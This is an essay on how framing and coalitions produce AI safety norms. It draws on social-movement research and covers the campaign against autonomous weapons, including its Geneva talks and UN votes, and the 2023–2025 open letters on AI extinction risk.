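# Framing and coalition-building for AI safety norms

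## How frames and coalitions produce norms

A norm is a shared standard for how a certain kind of actor ought to behave, whether or not it is law. AI safety norms apply to the companies that build AI systems, the governments that regulate or buy them, and the people who use them. Candidate norms include that a developer should test a powerful model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, and that a machine should never decide on its own whom to kill. Hardly anyone can establish such a standard alone. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, control the systems and know most about them. Governments can force others to comply. Civil society, meaning organised groups outside government and business such as charities, unions, churches and campaigns, can bring public pressure and give a rule moral standing. A coalition is a group of separate organisations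 that act together for a stated aim while keeping their other aims.

Coalitions for AI safety norms are hard to build because some prospective members see the problem as unsafe products, others as violated rights, and others as a chance of catastrophe. Sociologists and political scientists have studied comparable alliances for decades, mostly on other subjects such as nuclear weapons, women's suffrage, and the laws of war. Most of the concepts below come from that work.

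### The work of framing

A frame is an account of what is wrong, who is responsible and what should be done. In 1988, the sociologists David Snow and Robert Benford divided building a frame into three tasks. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) reviewed what researchers had since learned about each.

- Diagnostic framing identifies the problem and the party to blame. An AI example: "Companies are selling chatbots to children without checking whether they cause harm."
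- Prognostic framing sets out the remedy: "No chatbot for children should go on sale until an independent laboratory has tested it."
- Motivational framing gives people a reason to act: "The committee votes next month, and four of its members are undecided."

People who agree on a problem often disagree about who or what is to blame. In a study of the nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s, Benford found peace groups quarrelling bitterly over whether the threat came from moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, an outdated system of states, or one or both of the superpowers. People alarmed by a dangerous AI model can likewise blame the company's haste, rivalry between countries, the investors or the technology itself. Benford and Snow report that a movement's diagnosis tends to narrow the remedies its members consider reasonable. Campaigners who blame one careless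 firm will want it regulated, but national regulation will seem irrelevant to those who blame international rivalry.

Movements also divide over remedies. American opponents of the death penalty split into abolitionists, who wanted to end it, and litigators, who tried to save their clients one at a time, though the two groups still needed each other.

In a study of the disarmament movement, Benford found that activists who stressed the severity and urgency of the nuclear threat came to feel less able to do anything about it. They stayed motivated by appealing to duty instead. This should concern anyone who campaigns on extinction. The finding comes from only one movement, but the mechanism is plausible.

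Frame bridging means linking compatible frames that no organisation has yet connected. A union worried about automated dismissals and a privacy group worried about workplace surveillance might both back a rule that a human must review any decision to fire someone. West German activists did this on a large scale in the late 1980s, when they tied a campaign against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund to the concerns of peace, ecology, women's, neighbourhood and labour groups. Jürgen Gerhards and Dieter Rucht studied that campaign and one other, and proposed that a frame covering more problems can reach more social groups, provided that campaigners can plausibly connect the problems, but two campaigns are weak evidence for a general rule. Benford and Snow also cite cases in which movements stretched their frames to attract newcomers and set off disputes among existing members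 about purity and turf.

### Safety, rights and risk

Three frames recur in arguments about AI, and the clearest way to tell them apart is to ask who owes what to whom.

In the safety frame, AI is a product or system whose maker must keep it from causing harm. The maker owes care to users and to anyone else the product might injure, in the form of testing, warnings, repair or recall. The frame is modeled on the law and engineering of cars, drugs and aircraft.

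The rights frame starts from the person affected by AI, who already has a claim to such things as privacy or equal treatment. The duty to respect that claim falls on whoever uses the AI, often a public agency or an employer rather than the company that built it. A system can work exactly as its maker intended and still violate a right. For example, face recognition can violate people's privacy by accurately identifying everyone at a peaceful protest.

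In the risk frame, AI creates a chance of future harm, up to catastrophe or extinction, and developers and governments have a duty to everyone, possibly including people not yet born, to reduce that chance. No particular person can come forward as the one owed this duty.

The word "safety" appears in all three, which causes confusion. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compared two American texts that use the word. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights called for "safe and effective systems" and focused on audits, limits on data use, and harms such as discrimination. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, mainly targeted models that might cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage. A model could satisfy either text and fail the other. Wang asks of both, "safety for whom?" In the risk frame, the answer is humanity as a whole, with no further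 specification. That universality is essential to people worried about extinction, but to those who study how automated hiring treats women and racial minorities, it overlooks the people AI has already harmed.

### How a norm spreads

The standard account of how a new norm takes hold comes from the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink. Their paper *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) describes a life cycle with three stages, each involving different people with different motives.

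A norm first emerges because somebody, known as a norm entrepreneur, argues for it. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He and his colleagues promoted through it the idea that armies should treat the wounded and their medics as neutral. Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from, and the organisation's other work can shape the norm it promotes. The International Labour Organisation, where employers and unions sit beside governments, produces different norms from the World Bank, with its staff of economists.

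If enough states adopt the norm, it reaches a tipping point and cascades. Other states then adopt it quickly, even where no domestic movement demands it, because they want to look legitimate, conform with their peers, and be well thought of. For example, after the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, it took until 1930 for twenty states to give women the vote, but about forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. In the last stage, internalisation, people stop debating the norm and take it for granted, as most people now do with women's right to vote.

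Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that tipping rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted a norm. This figure fits both suffrage and the landmine ban, which some 60 states supported by May 1997. They add that some adopters matter more than others, because a norm cannot achieve its purpose without certain "critical" states. They present both points as tentative. Many norms never reach the tipping point, and they concede that scholars have no theory of why tipping occurs and cannot predict when it will.

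The account is about states, so it needs some adjustment before it can be applied to AI, where a handful of companies are responsible for much of the conduct at issue. Finnemore and Sikkink do note an exception in which environmental campaigners went directly to a polluting firm, McDonald's, over its clamshell sandwich boxes. Because there are so few frontier developers, the number that adopt a norm matters far less than which developers adopt it and whether their host states do.

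Two further points in Finnemore and Sikkink's account are useful for judging AI norms. The first is that excuses are a sign that a norm exists, because people expect a reason from anyone who breaks one. A developer that releases a model without the customary safety report, and then feels obliged to explain why, is behaving as if there were a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink deliberately separate this from compliance, since a norm can exist while actors regularly break it. The second is that a norm usually has to enter specific international rules and organisations before it cascades, because written rules settle what counts as a violation and how others should respond to one, although suffrage cascaded without any such international rules.

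### Two obstacles

Some causes become norms more easily than others. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink found in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998) that transnational campaigns organised most effectively around two kinds of issue. The first is bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially when a short and clear causal chain links the harm to someone responsible. Examples include the campaigns against foot-binding in China and female genital mutilation in Kenya. The second is legal equality of opportunity, where the law denies a group something open to others, as electoral law once denied women the vote.

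Their conclusion comes from case studies, and the cases differ from AI in one respect. *New human rights issues: understanding their contentious rise* restates the pattern that in most successful human rights campaigns, the perpetrators have been states and the violations have usually involved death, torture or discrimination. Victims in those cases had the hard but well-defined task of alerting the world to breaches of standards that nearly everyone already acknowledged.

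Set against this pattern, the worst harms that people predict from AI present two difficulties.

The first is that they have no identified victims, meaning no particular person or group known to have been harmed. AI has already harmed people, such as applicants turned down by biased hiring systems and women whose faces were put into pornographic deepfakes, but the risk frame concerns future harm that may never come. The causal chain in that frame is also long. For a company's decision to train a model to lead to catastrophe, the model must have a dangerous capability, someone must misuse it or people must lose control of it, and whatever defences exist must fail. Informed people dispute every one of these steps.

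The second difficulty is the lack of a legal anchor, meaning an existing treaty, statute or constitutional text that a campaign can say someone is breaking. Rights campaigners can usually name one, such as a data protection statute or a constitutional guarantee of equal treatment, and safety campaigners can often borrow from product liability. But people who object that a company is training a system too dangerous to exist have had few settled texts to cite.

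A legal anchor is a resource that a campaign on any subject may have or lack. It differs from Keck and Sikkink's category of legal equality, which describes the content of a grievance: that the law gives one group fewer chances than another. The early suffragists had a clear equality grievance but very little legal anchor, since the statutes of the day excluded them. A campaign against torture today has an anchor in treaty law and needs no argument about equality.

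Campaigners commonly assume that a lack of identified victims greatly weakens their appeals, because of what psychologists call the identifiable victim effect. *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) describes the widespread belief that people will spend more to save identified victims than to save an equal number of statistical ones, and examines four possible causes. The experiment closest to the AI case is in *Helping a victim or helping the victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003), which asked laboratory subjects to compensate others who lost money. Subjects were more willing to compensate losers who had already been chosen than losers who were about to be chosen, although they learned nothing about the losers as people in either condition. The victims of a future catastrophe are also not yet determined.

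The wider literature has held up badly, however. Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis of 41 effects from 22 experiments found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying the victim and helping, which means that identification accounts for a quarter of one per cent of the variation in helping. The largest studies found correlations near zero, including one of 0.004 with 12,802 participants. When Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed the same experiments and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average fell to 0.002, and they judged the evidence for no effect to be strong.

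Attempts to replicate individual experiments support the same conclusion. *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replication attempts, covers an influential 2007 experiment by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic on donations to identifiable and statistical victims. It lists one attempt, which failed, with an effect size of zero to three decimal places. An experiment by Kogut and Ritov had found that identifying a sick child by name, age and picture raised willingness to give when there was one child but not when there were eight. A close replication with 1,835 Americans, a sample large enough to detect a far smaller effect than the original, found no effect of identification, number, or the two combined.

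Neither replication repeated the 2003 comparison between determined and undetermined victims, so that result could still be sound, but it would be rash to rely on it. The claim that the public cannot care about people who might be harmed later goes well beyond the evidence.

A better argument that the lack of identified victims is an obstacle rests on what victims can do, more than on donors' feelings. A person already harmed can testify to a committee, bring a lawsuit or give an interview, and her case ties a particular injury to a particular company. Part of what she supplies is what Benford and Snow call empirical credibility, meaning that a movement can point to something in the world as evidence for its diagnosis. Many of the studies they review find that movements identify victims and emphasise their suffering, but Benford and Snow reject the claim that every movement's frame must contain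 an injustice. Identified victims therefore help considerably, but a movement can sometimes find substitutes. The disarmament groups, which were also warning of a catastrophe that had not happened, recruited former members of the defence establishment such as Daniel Ellsberg to speak for them, and so relied on the speakers' credibility instead of victims'.

### How unlike groups combine

A coalition for an AI norm has to include people who hold different frames. Scholars have described several ways such people act together, and these arrangements break down for different reasons.

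An incompletely theorised agreement is an agreement on a policy among people who disagree about the reasons for it. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed the idea to explain how judges and legislators make decisions without first agreeing on philosophy. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a standard example. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to a split between AI researchers who worked on present harms, such as algorithmic bias, and those who worked on the long-term dangers of advanced systems. They argue that such an agreement is appropriate when a disagreement looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. For example, both groups can support the same bill against AI-generated disinformation, the first to protect the next election and the second because a society that can no longer establish facts will handle later and larger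 dangers badly. Stix and Maas see similar openings in military AI, in norms for publishing research that others could misuse, and in limits on opaque technology that shapes people's behaviour.

Stix and Maas use three historical cases to argue that unity helps a research community shape policy. Biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 set common standards for work on recombinant DNA. A community of technical and social scientists that stayed united on concrete goals helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers had a public dispute in 2003 and, by their account, lost their chance to influence policy. Three selected cases cannot establish that unity or its absence caused these outcomes, and Stix and Maas claim only that fragmentation "may have contributed" in the nanotechnology case.

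An agreement that leaves the underlying disagreement unexamined may collapse over the next question, because nobody knows where that disagreement will resurface. An early deal on one policy can also cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better one. If the parties are careless, they may settle on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which commits no one to anything.

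In 1983 the American economist Bruce Yandle described how moral and commercial interests can support the same rule. Some American states and counties banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to close on Sundays. Yandle claimed that regulation tends to last when it has both kinds of supporter, because the Baptists justify it publicly while the bootleggers, who have money at stake, work quietly to keep it in place. An AI equivalent would be a licensing scheme that a campaign group supports because it fears dangerous models and that a large developer supports because small rivals could not afford the licence.

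"Bootlegger" is an easy label to apply to any company that favours regulation, and it proves less than people who use it tend to think, because a firm can profit from a good rule. The idea draws attention to how rules are drafted. Baptists and bootleggers can agree that there should be a law and still want different thresholds, exemptions and penalties, and the side with more lawyers has an advantage in arguing over those details.

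A shared term can also bring groups together. Sociologists of science, beginning with Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer in 1989, use the term "boundary object" for something definite enough for several communities to share and loose enough for each to interpret in its own way. Wang argues that "AI safety" is one. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI put civil rights, job disruption, biological security and the monitoring of foreign actors who train models under the heading of safe and trustworthy AI, so people from each of those fields could find their own concern in it. Wang thinks this openness makes collaboration possible. In his example of how it can go wrong, American export controls on advanced chips are mostly about competition with China, but once people speak of an AI cold war, they treat the controls as a safety measure and stop discussing whether the rivalry itself makes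 catastrophe more likely.

Parties to an incompletely theorised agreement support the same policy for different reasons. People who gather around a boundary object share a term but may disagree about policy, and they can go for years without discovering this, until someone has to write the rule down. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that written rules help a norm spread by specifying what counts as a violation, which is the question a loose term lets people leave unsettled.

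### Length against breadth

Adding clauses to a coalition's common text tends to reduce the number of groups that will sign it. Suppose that a group accepts each clause with probability 0.98, independently of the others, and signs only if it accepts them all. It then signs a text of *n* clauses with probability 0.98 to the power *n*. Out of a hundred such groups, about 98 would sign a declaration with one clause, but only about 50 would sign one with 34, the number of principles in a declaration by one of the cross-party coalitions discussed later.

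This calculation is only an illustration, because groups in a real negotiation do not judge clauses independently. A group that accepts the first ten clauses probably sympathizes with the drafters in general, so it will accept the next ten more readily than the calculation implies. Many groups will also accept a clause they dislike to get one they want.

Clauses can attract members as well as repel them. A church may take no interest in a text about testing procedures until it mentions children, and a union may wait for a line about jobs. With the numbers above, adding a thirty-fifth clause loses the coalition about one signatory in expectation, so the coalition grows if the clause brings in two groups that would otherwise have stayed away. Gerhards and Rucht's hypothesis about broad frames depends on such clauses existing, and also on their proviso that the newcomers see a plausible connection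 between the clause that attracted them and the rest of the text.

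## The campaign against autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks its own targets. After a person switches it on, sensors and stored descriptions of targets determine what it hits, and nobody has to approve the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know which target it will hit, or when and where. A drone is not an autonomous weapon if a person makes those decisions remotely, and some autonomous weapons use no AI. Campaigners call autonomous weapons "killer robots" and have sought a treaty against them since 2013. They can appeal to a large body of law on the conduct of war, but they can name hardly any confirmed victims.

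### The landmine ban as a model

Six non-governmental organisations started the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. The Red Cross estimated that mines were then killing or maiming about 2,000 people a month, many of them farmers and children in countries where war had ended. Survivors spoke for the campaign. Tun Channareth, a Cambodian who had lost both legs to a mine, accepted the Nobel Peace Prize on its behalf in 1997.

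The campaign based its case on international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Under that law, armies must distinguish civilians from fighters and must not use weapons that cause needless suffering. A mine explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it, so campaigners could argue that a ban would only make explicit what the law already implied.

Governments first negotiated over landmines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols restricting particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus, and in May 1996 they agreed on restrictions but no ban. That October Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, invited any willing government to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a treaty banning mines. A core group of small and middle-sized states, including Austria, Norway and South Africa, led the drafting outside the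 convention, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

More than 160 states eventually joined the ban, but in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, gave notice that they were leaving it.

### What the new campaign could and could not copy

Jody Williams, who had coordinated the landmine campaign and shared its Nobel Prize, helped to found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, another landmine campaign veteran, became its coordinator. They reused the earlier campaign's format of a broad alliance of organisations, one demand, a blunt name, and constant lobbying of diplomats in Geneva. The alliance had over 250 member organisations in more than 70 countries when Stop Killer Robots (2024) addressed the Geneva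 talks, and more than 300 by late 2026.

The campaign against autonomous weapons could not use survivors as speakers. Like the disarmament groups of the 1980s, it found other speakers, and it came to rely on AI researchers, Nobel laureates, religious leaders and the UN Secretary-General.

Autonomous weapons were also harder to show people than landmines. A campaigner can put a disarmed mine on a minister's desk, but autonomy is a way of operating that an engineer may be able to add to an existing drone with new software. The drafters of a ban have to decide how much autonomy is too much.

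### Who decides that a cause is a cause

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, traces the campaign's roots to at least 2004, well before its launch in early 2013. In *Lost Causes* (2014), the political scientist Charli Carpenter suggests that delays like this one can result from what she calls agenda vetting. In any network of advocacy groups, a few central organisations have the money, contacts and reputation to make other groups and governments take an issue seriously. On weapons, these are the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch. People with a new cause pitch it to the central organisations, and most pitches fail. The central organisations consider the merits of a cause, but also whether it suits their mandate, who else is working on it, and how it would fit with their existing causes.

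In 2009 a few roboticists and philosophers founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which had expertise but little reach. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban. The coalition launched five months later, and before the end of 2013 the members of the weapons convention had agreed to discuss the subject.

This is hard to explain with any theory that attributes a campaign's success or failure to its issue alone, as Keck and Sikkink's emphasis on bodily harm and short causal chains tends to do. Autonomous weapons had no more victims in 2013 than in 2009, and the main difference was who had adopted the cause. Vetting was probably not the only reason for the change, since American drone strikes were also getting heavy news coverage by 2012.

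The campaign's focus also changed under the leadership of Human Rights Watch, an organisation of lawyers and investigators that documents harm to civilians. The roboticists' founding aims had included keeping nuclear weapons off unmanned vehicles and robot weapons out of space, but the campaign concentrated on whether a machine could obey the laws of war.

### From civilian protection to human control

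The campaign first argued that machines could not make the judgements that the laws of war require to protect civilians. An attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, take feasible precautions, and avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. But the argument rests on a prediction about technology, which could turn out false. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that machines, having no fear or anger, might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, in which case concern for civilians would be a reason to build the weapons.

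Relying on existing humanitarian law also has a drawback. Everyone agrees that this law already covers autonomous weapons, so opponents can say that no new law is needed. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, record another objection, that new norms would draw attention away from applying the old ones. A campaign with no existing law to cite would at least avoid these objections.

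Campaigners turned to the Martens clause for a principle that did not depend on error rates. Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate, proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899 to cover cases the treaties left out. Under its modern wording, people in such cases remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch argued in 2018 that a machine without compassion violates the principles of humanity, and that opinion polls and researchers' open letters showed what the public conscience dictated.

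Lawyers disagree about whether the Martens Clause can outlaw a weapon by itself or only guides the reading of other rules. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice praised the clause as a way of dealing with fast-changing military technology, but could not conclude that using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in every circumstance. The clause is therefore unlikely to settle whether autonomous weapons are lawful.

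The appeal to humanity introduced a second frame, human dignity. On this view, it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill a person, even if it chooses the correct target, because the decision reduces that person to data. The campaign calls this "digital dehumanisation". The argument does not depend on how accurate the weapons are, but it is hard to turn into a rule that a defence ministry could apply.

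"Meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 put into circulation in 2013, helped with that. It is a requirement rather than a prohibition, and people can support it whether they care about civilians, dignity, or having someone to hold responsible. It is a good example of what Wang calls a boundary object, with the usual difficulty that somebody must eventually define it. Pentagon policy has used the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" since 2012. By September 2025, delegates in Geneva were debating the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). That wording seems to combine the two earlier phrases.

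The campaign's demand changed along with its framing. It now wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict other autonomous weapons.

### Researchers and company staff

Belfield's study covers activism by people who work in AI from 2013 to 2019. In July 2015 AI and robotics researchers published an open letter on autonomous weapons, and about 4,500 researchers eventually signed it. In April 2018 fifty researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean technical university, because they believed one of its centres was developing such weapons with the arms maker Hanwha Systems. KAIST soon made clear that it would not develop autonomous weapons.

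Company staff had a different kind of leverage. Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. When this became public in March 2018, 3,000 employees signed a letter against it. By June, Google had said it would not renew the contract and had published principles for its use of AI.

Belfield explains these results in two ways. First, the researchers formed what political scientists call an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about their field and want the same policy. They had access to diplomats and executives, and they joined the debate before its terms were settled. Second, they were employees whom companies could not easily replace. Specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, and in a small British survey 16 per cent of people in AI had left a company over a product they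 thought harmful, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers.

He saw that this power might not last, because universities were training many more specialists, who might not share the older researchers' outlook. The power also varied by firm. Google, which sells to the public, was more vulnerable to bad publicity than Palantir, which sells to large clients. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Even when staff stop a contract, a government can take the work to another supplier.

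Belfield also thought the campaign's prospects resembled those of the landmine and cluster-munition campaigns at a similar stage. But the campaign against autonomous weapons has now gone thirteen years without a treaty, whereas the landmine campaign got one in five.

### The talks in Geneva and the votes in New York

Experts began meeting under the weapons convention in 2014 and had agreed on eleven guiding principles by 2019. At the convention's review conference in December 2021, Russia, the United States and other countries refused a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) reports that Stop Killer Robots said hope of progress there had vanished. Activists looked to a separate process like the one that had produced the landmine ban.

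Supporters stayed in the convention but also took their campaign to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. Drafts go first to its First Committee, where every member state also has a seat. The counts below come from Computer Weekly's *UN disarmament body calls for global action on autonomous weapons* (2023), Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) and The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*.

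| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | What the states asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the Secretary-General |
| General Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | The same |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Informal consultations in New York |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of draft elements, "with a view to future negotiation" |
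| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiation of an instrument |

Support stayed about level while the request grew from a report to a negotiation. In 2026 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. China says it favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured", according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. None of these votes is binding on any state.

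The expert group in Geneva had a mandate to draft elements of an instrument by consensus and report to the review conference of November 2026. In September 2025, 42 states declared the draft ready for negotiation. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, leaving open whether an instrument would be binding. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the text "significantly watered down".

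The review conference opened on 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda because it objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, take part in the debate. No other state backed Russia, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, but one objection was enough to stop the agenda, and delegates spent much of the week in closed informal meetings. Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, wanted to start negotiating binding rules. The United States had proposed five years of work on a non-binding text.

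Early on 21 November the 128 parties gave the expert group another two years. The group is to "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028, again by consensus, and then recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that the Secretary-General had wanted a binding deal by the end of 2026. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International told reporters that the states were "pushing the can down the road" (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

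### Why there is no treaty

One explanation is that campaigners had no victims to point to. Belfield noted that they had no figures on the weapons' humanitarian impact and would have none until armies used them. Russia took advantage of this. It argued in 2017 that there was no point in banning things that did not yet exist, according to *Rusia nuk i përmbahet ndalimit të robotë vrasës*, an Albanian-language news item that relays a trade publication.

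That argument is getting weaker, though it is unclear by how much. Agence France-Presse writes that Russia has reportedly used fully autonomous drones to deadly effect in Ukraine, while experts cited by the German agency DPA see no evidence yet that such weapons are in use. Ukrainian civilians describe feeling "hunted" by drones, but people under attack cannot tell whether a pilot or software selected the target, and armies rarely disclose it. Autonomous weapons may therefore already have victims who cannot testify that such a weapon attacked them.

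Yet the lack of victims cannot explain which governments are holding out. More than 160 states voted to negotiate without seeing any survivors, and the governments that refuse are not doing so because there are none. Members of the same convention set a precedent in 1995 when they banned lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, before armies had brought them into general use. The United States dropped its objections to that ban, and the weapon had limited military value.

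Opposition from powerful states explains the deadlock in Geneva much better. Accounts differ on how many states are responsible, and which ones. One diplomat told Agence France-Presse that a single delegation was actively opposing negotiations, while Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "nobody's innocent". Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which summarises reporting by The Guardian, lists France and Germany among the states against a binding law, but IBTimes UK lists both among those demanding a timetable for one.

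But the great powers also stayed out of the landmine ban, and it was adopted anyway. Their opposition can block a treaty only where decisions need consensus. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states that spoke for a treaty at the 2026 conference, and those states could negotiate one elsewhere. The usual objection, which diplomats raised in 2021, is that a ban among countries that do not make the weapons would be of little use. The norm life cycle's concept of "critical" states raises the same concern. The campaign reasonably replies that these weapons are cheap and will spread, so a treaty could bind many future users. The departures from the landmine treaty suggest that this argument may not persuade a country next to Russia.

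The two explanations probably work together. Mines and cluster munitions had left survivors, powerful states defended both weapons, and willing states banned them outside the convention, in 1997 and 2008. Blinding lasers had no known group of victims, but the major powers dropped their opposition and the convention banned them. Autonomous weapons have powerful defenders and almost no identified victims. Survivors seem to matter less for persuading opposing states than for giving willing states a reason to act without them, because every mine a signatory destroyed could prevent an injury, whatever the United States or Russia did. Four weapons are too few to establish this, and they differ in other ways, above all in how much armies expect to gain from them.

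## The extinction-risk statements of 2023 to 2025

Between 2023 and 2025, people who feared that advanced AI might end humanity relied largely on open letters. Campaigners against autonomous weapons could at least cite the laws of war, but this group had no comparable law to cite and no victims to speak for them. Two American nonprofits organised the three best-known letters. Because signing was voluntary, the lists of names show fairly well which wording each kind of supporter would accept.

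### Wording and demands

OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which works on large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The open letter called on every AI lab to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a pause if the labs did not stop quickly. Labs and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols. The letter runs to about 600 words and also covers propaganda, lost jobs, new regulators, watermarks and legal liability. It does not use the word "extinction", though it includes the question of whether we should develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

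On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The preamble is more than twice as long as the statement, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). In it, CAIS explains that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the danger seriously. An expert who worries privately but expects colleagues to laugh has a reason to keep quiet, and seeing those colleagues' signatures removes much of that reason.

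FLI tried again in October 2025 with the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that the work would be safe and the result controllable, and "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the text. The launch counts in the table come from Kahn (2023), Goudarzi (2023) and TIME, and the later counts come from the Future of Life Institute.

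| | Pause letter | Statement on AI Risk | Statement on Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2023 | May 2023 | October 2025 |
| Length | About 600 words | 22 words | 30 words |
| Demand | Six-month halt to training beyond GPT-4 | None | Ban on superintelligence until two conditions hold |
| Who would have to act | The few labs able to exceed GPT-4 | Nobody in particular | Governments, and anyone building superintelligence |
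| Signatures at launch | Over 1,100 | Over 350 | Over 700 |
| Signatures by August 2026 | 31,810 | | 134,015 |

Signature counts are a poor guide to how widely people accepted each text. CAIS confirmed its signatories by email or personal contact. FLI opened its letter to the public, and pranksters added false names before it tightened its checks. The longest text also drew more signatories at launch than the shortest, although a longer text would be expected to draw fewer.

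The effect of brevity is clearer in the variety of signatories. TIME reported that the organisers kept the 2025 text minimal to attract a diverse group. Steve Bannon, an ally of President Trump, signed it, as did Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories included evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope, Prince Harry and Beatrice Fihn, who later criticised the slow pace of talks on autonomous weapons. The Center for AI Safety called this the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

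### Which developers signed

FLI's list of prominent signatories to the pause letter includes three research scientists at Google's AI lab DeepMind and the chief executives of two smaller developers, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Nobody on the list worked at OpenAI or at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The list is a sample, so less prominent staff at those two companies may have signed.

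In May 2023, the chief executives of the three leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. Microsoft's chief technology officer and many senior scientists also signed. Meta's leaders did not, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

Support from developers in 2025 came mainly from staff. TIME reported that Leo Gao was the only current OpenAI employee to sign at launch. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* later listed researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and two AI company executives, Mostaque and Peng Zhang. The institute heavily publicised its famous signatories, and Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were not among those it named.

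A few people signed all three texts, including Mostaque and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies modern AI, signed the second and third. Fortune (2023) reported that he had refused to sign the pause letter because he thought people in China would carry on if Americans stopped. That objection applies at least as strongly to the prohibition he endorsed in 2025, although it concerns systems that nobody had yet built.

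### Why the chief executives signed the sentence

A signature doesn't show why someone signed, so any explanation is partly guesswork, but the wording is the best clue. In Benford and Snow's terms, the CAIS sentence contains a diagnosis but no blame and no remedy, so Altman could sign it and immediately start training a new model.

Complying with the pause letter would have hurt AI labs, above all OpenAI. Its drafters set the limit at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI had already released. The software engineer Diomidis Spinellis objected in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that this would mainly stop OpenAI while everyone else caught up. Even a chief executive who wanted a general slowdown would have had reason to refuse, because he could not be sure that his rivals would stop. FLI suspected that the labs would welcome a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue.

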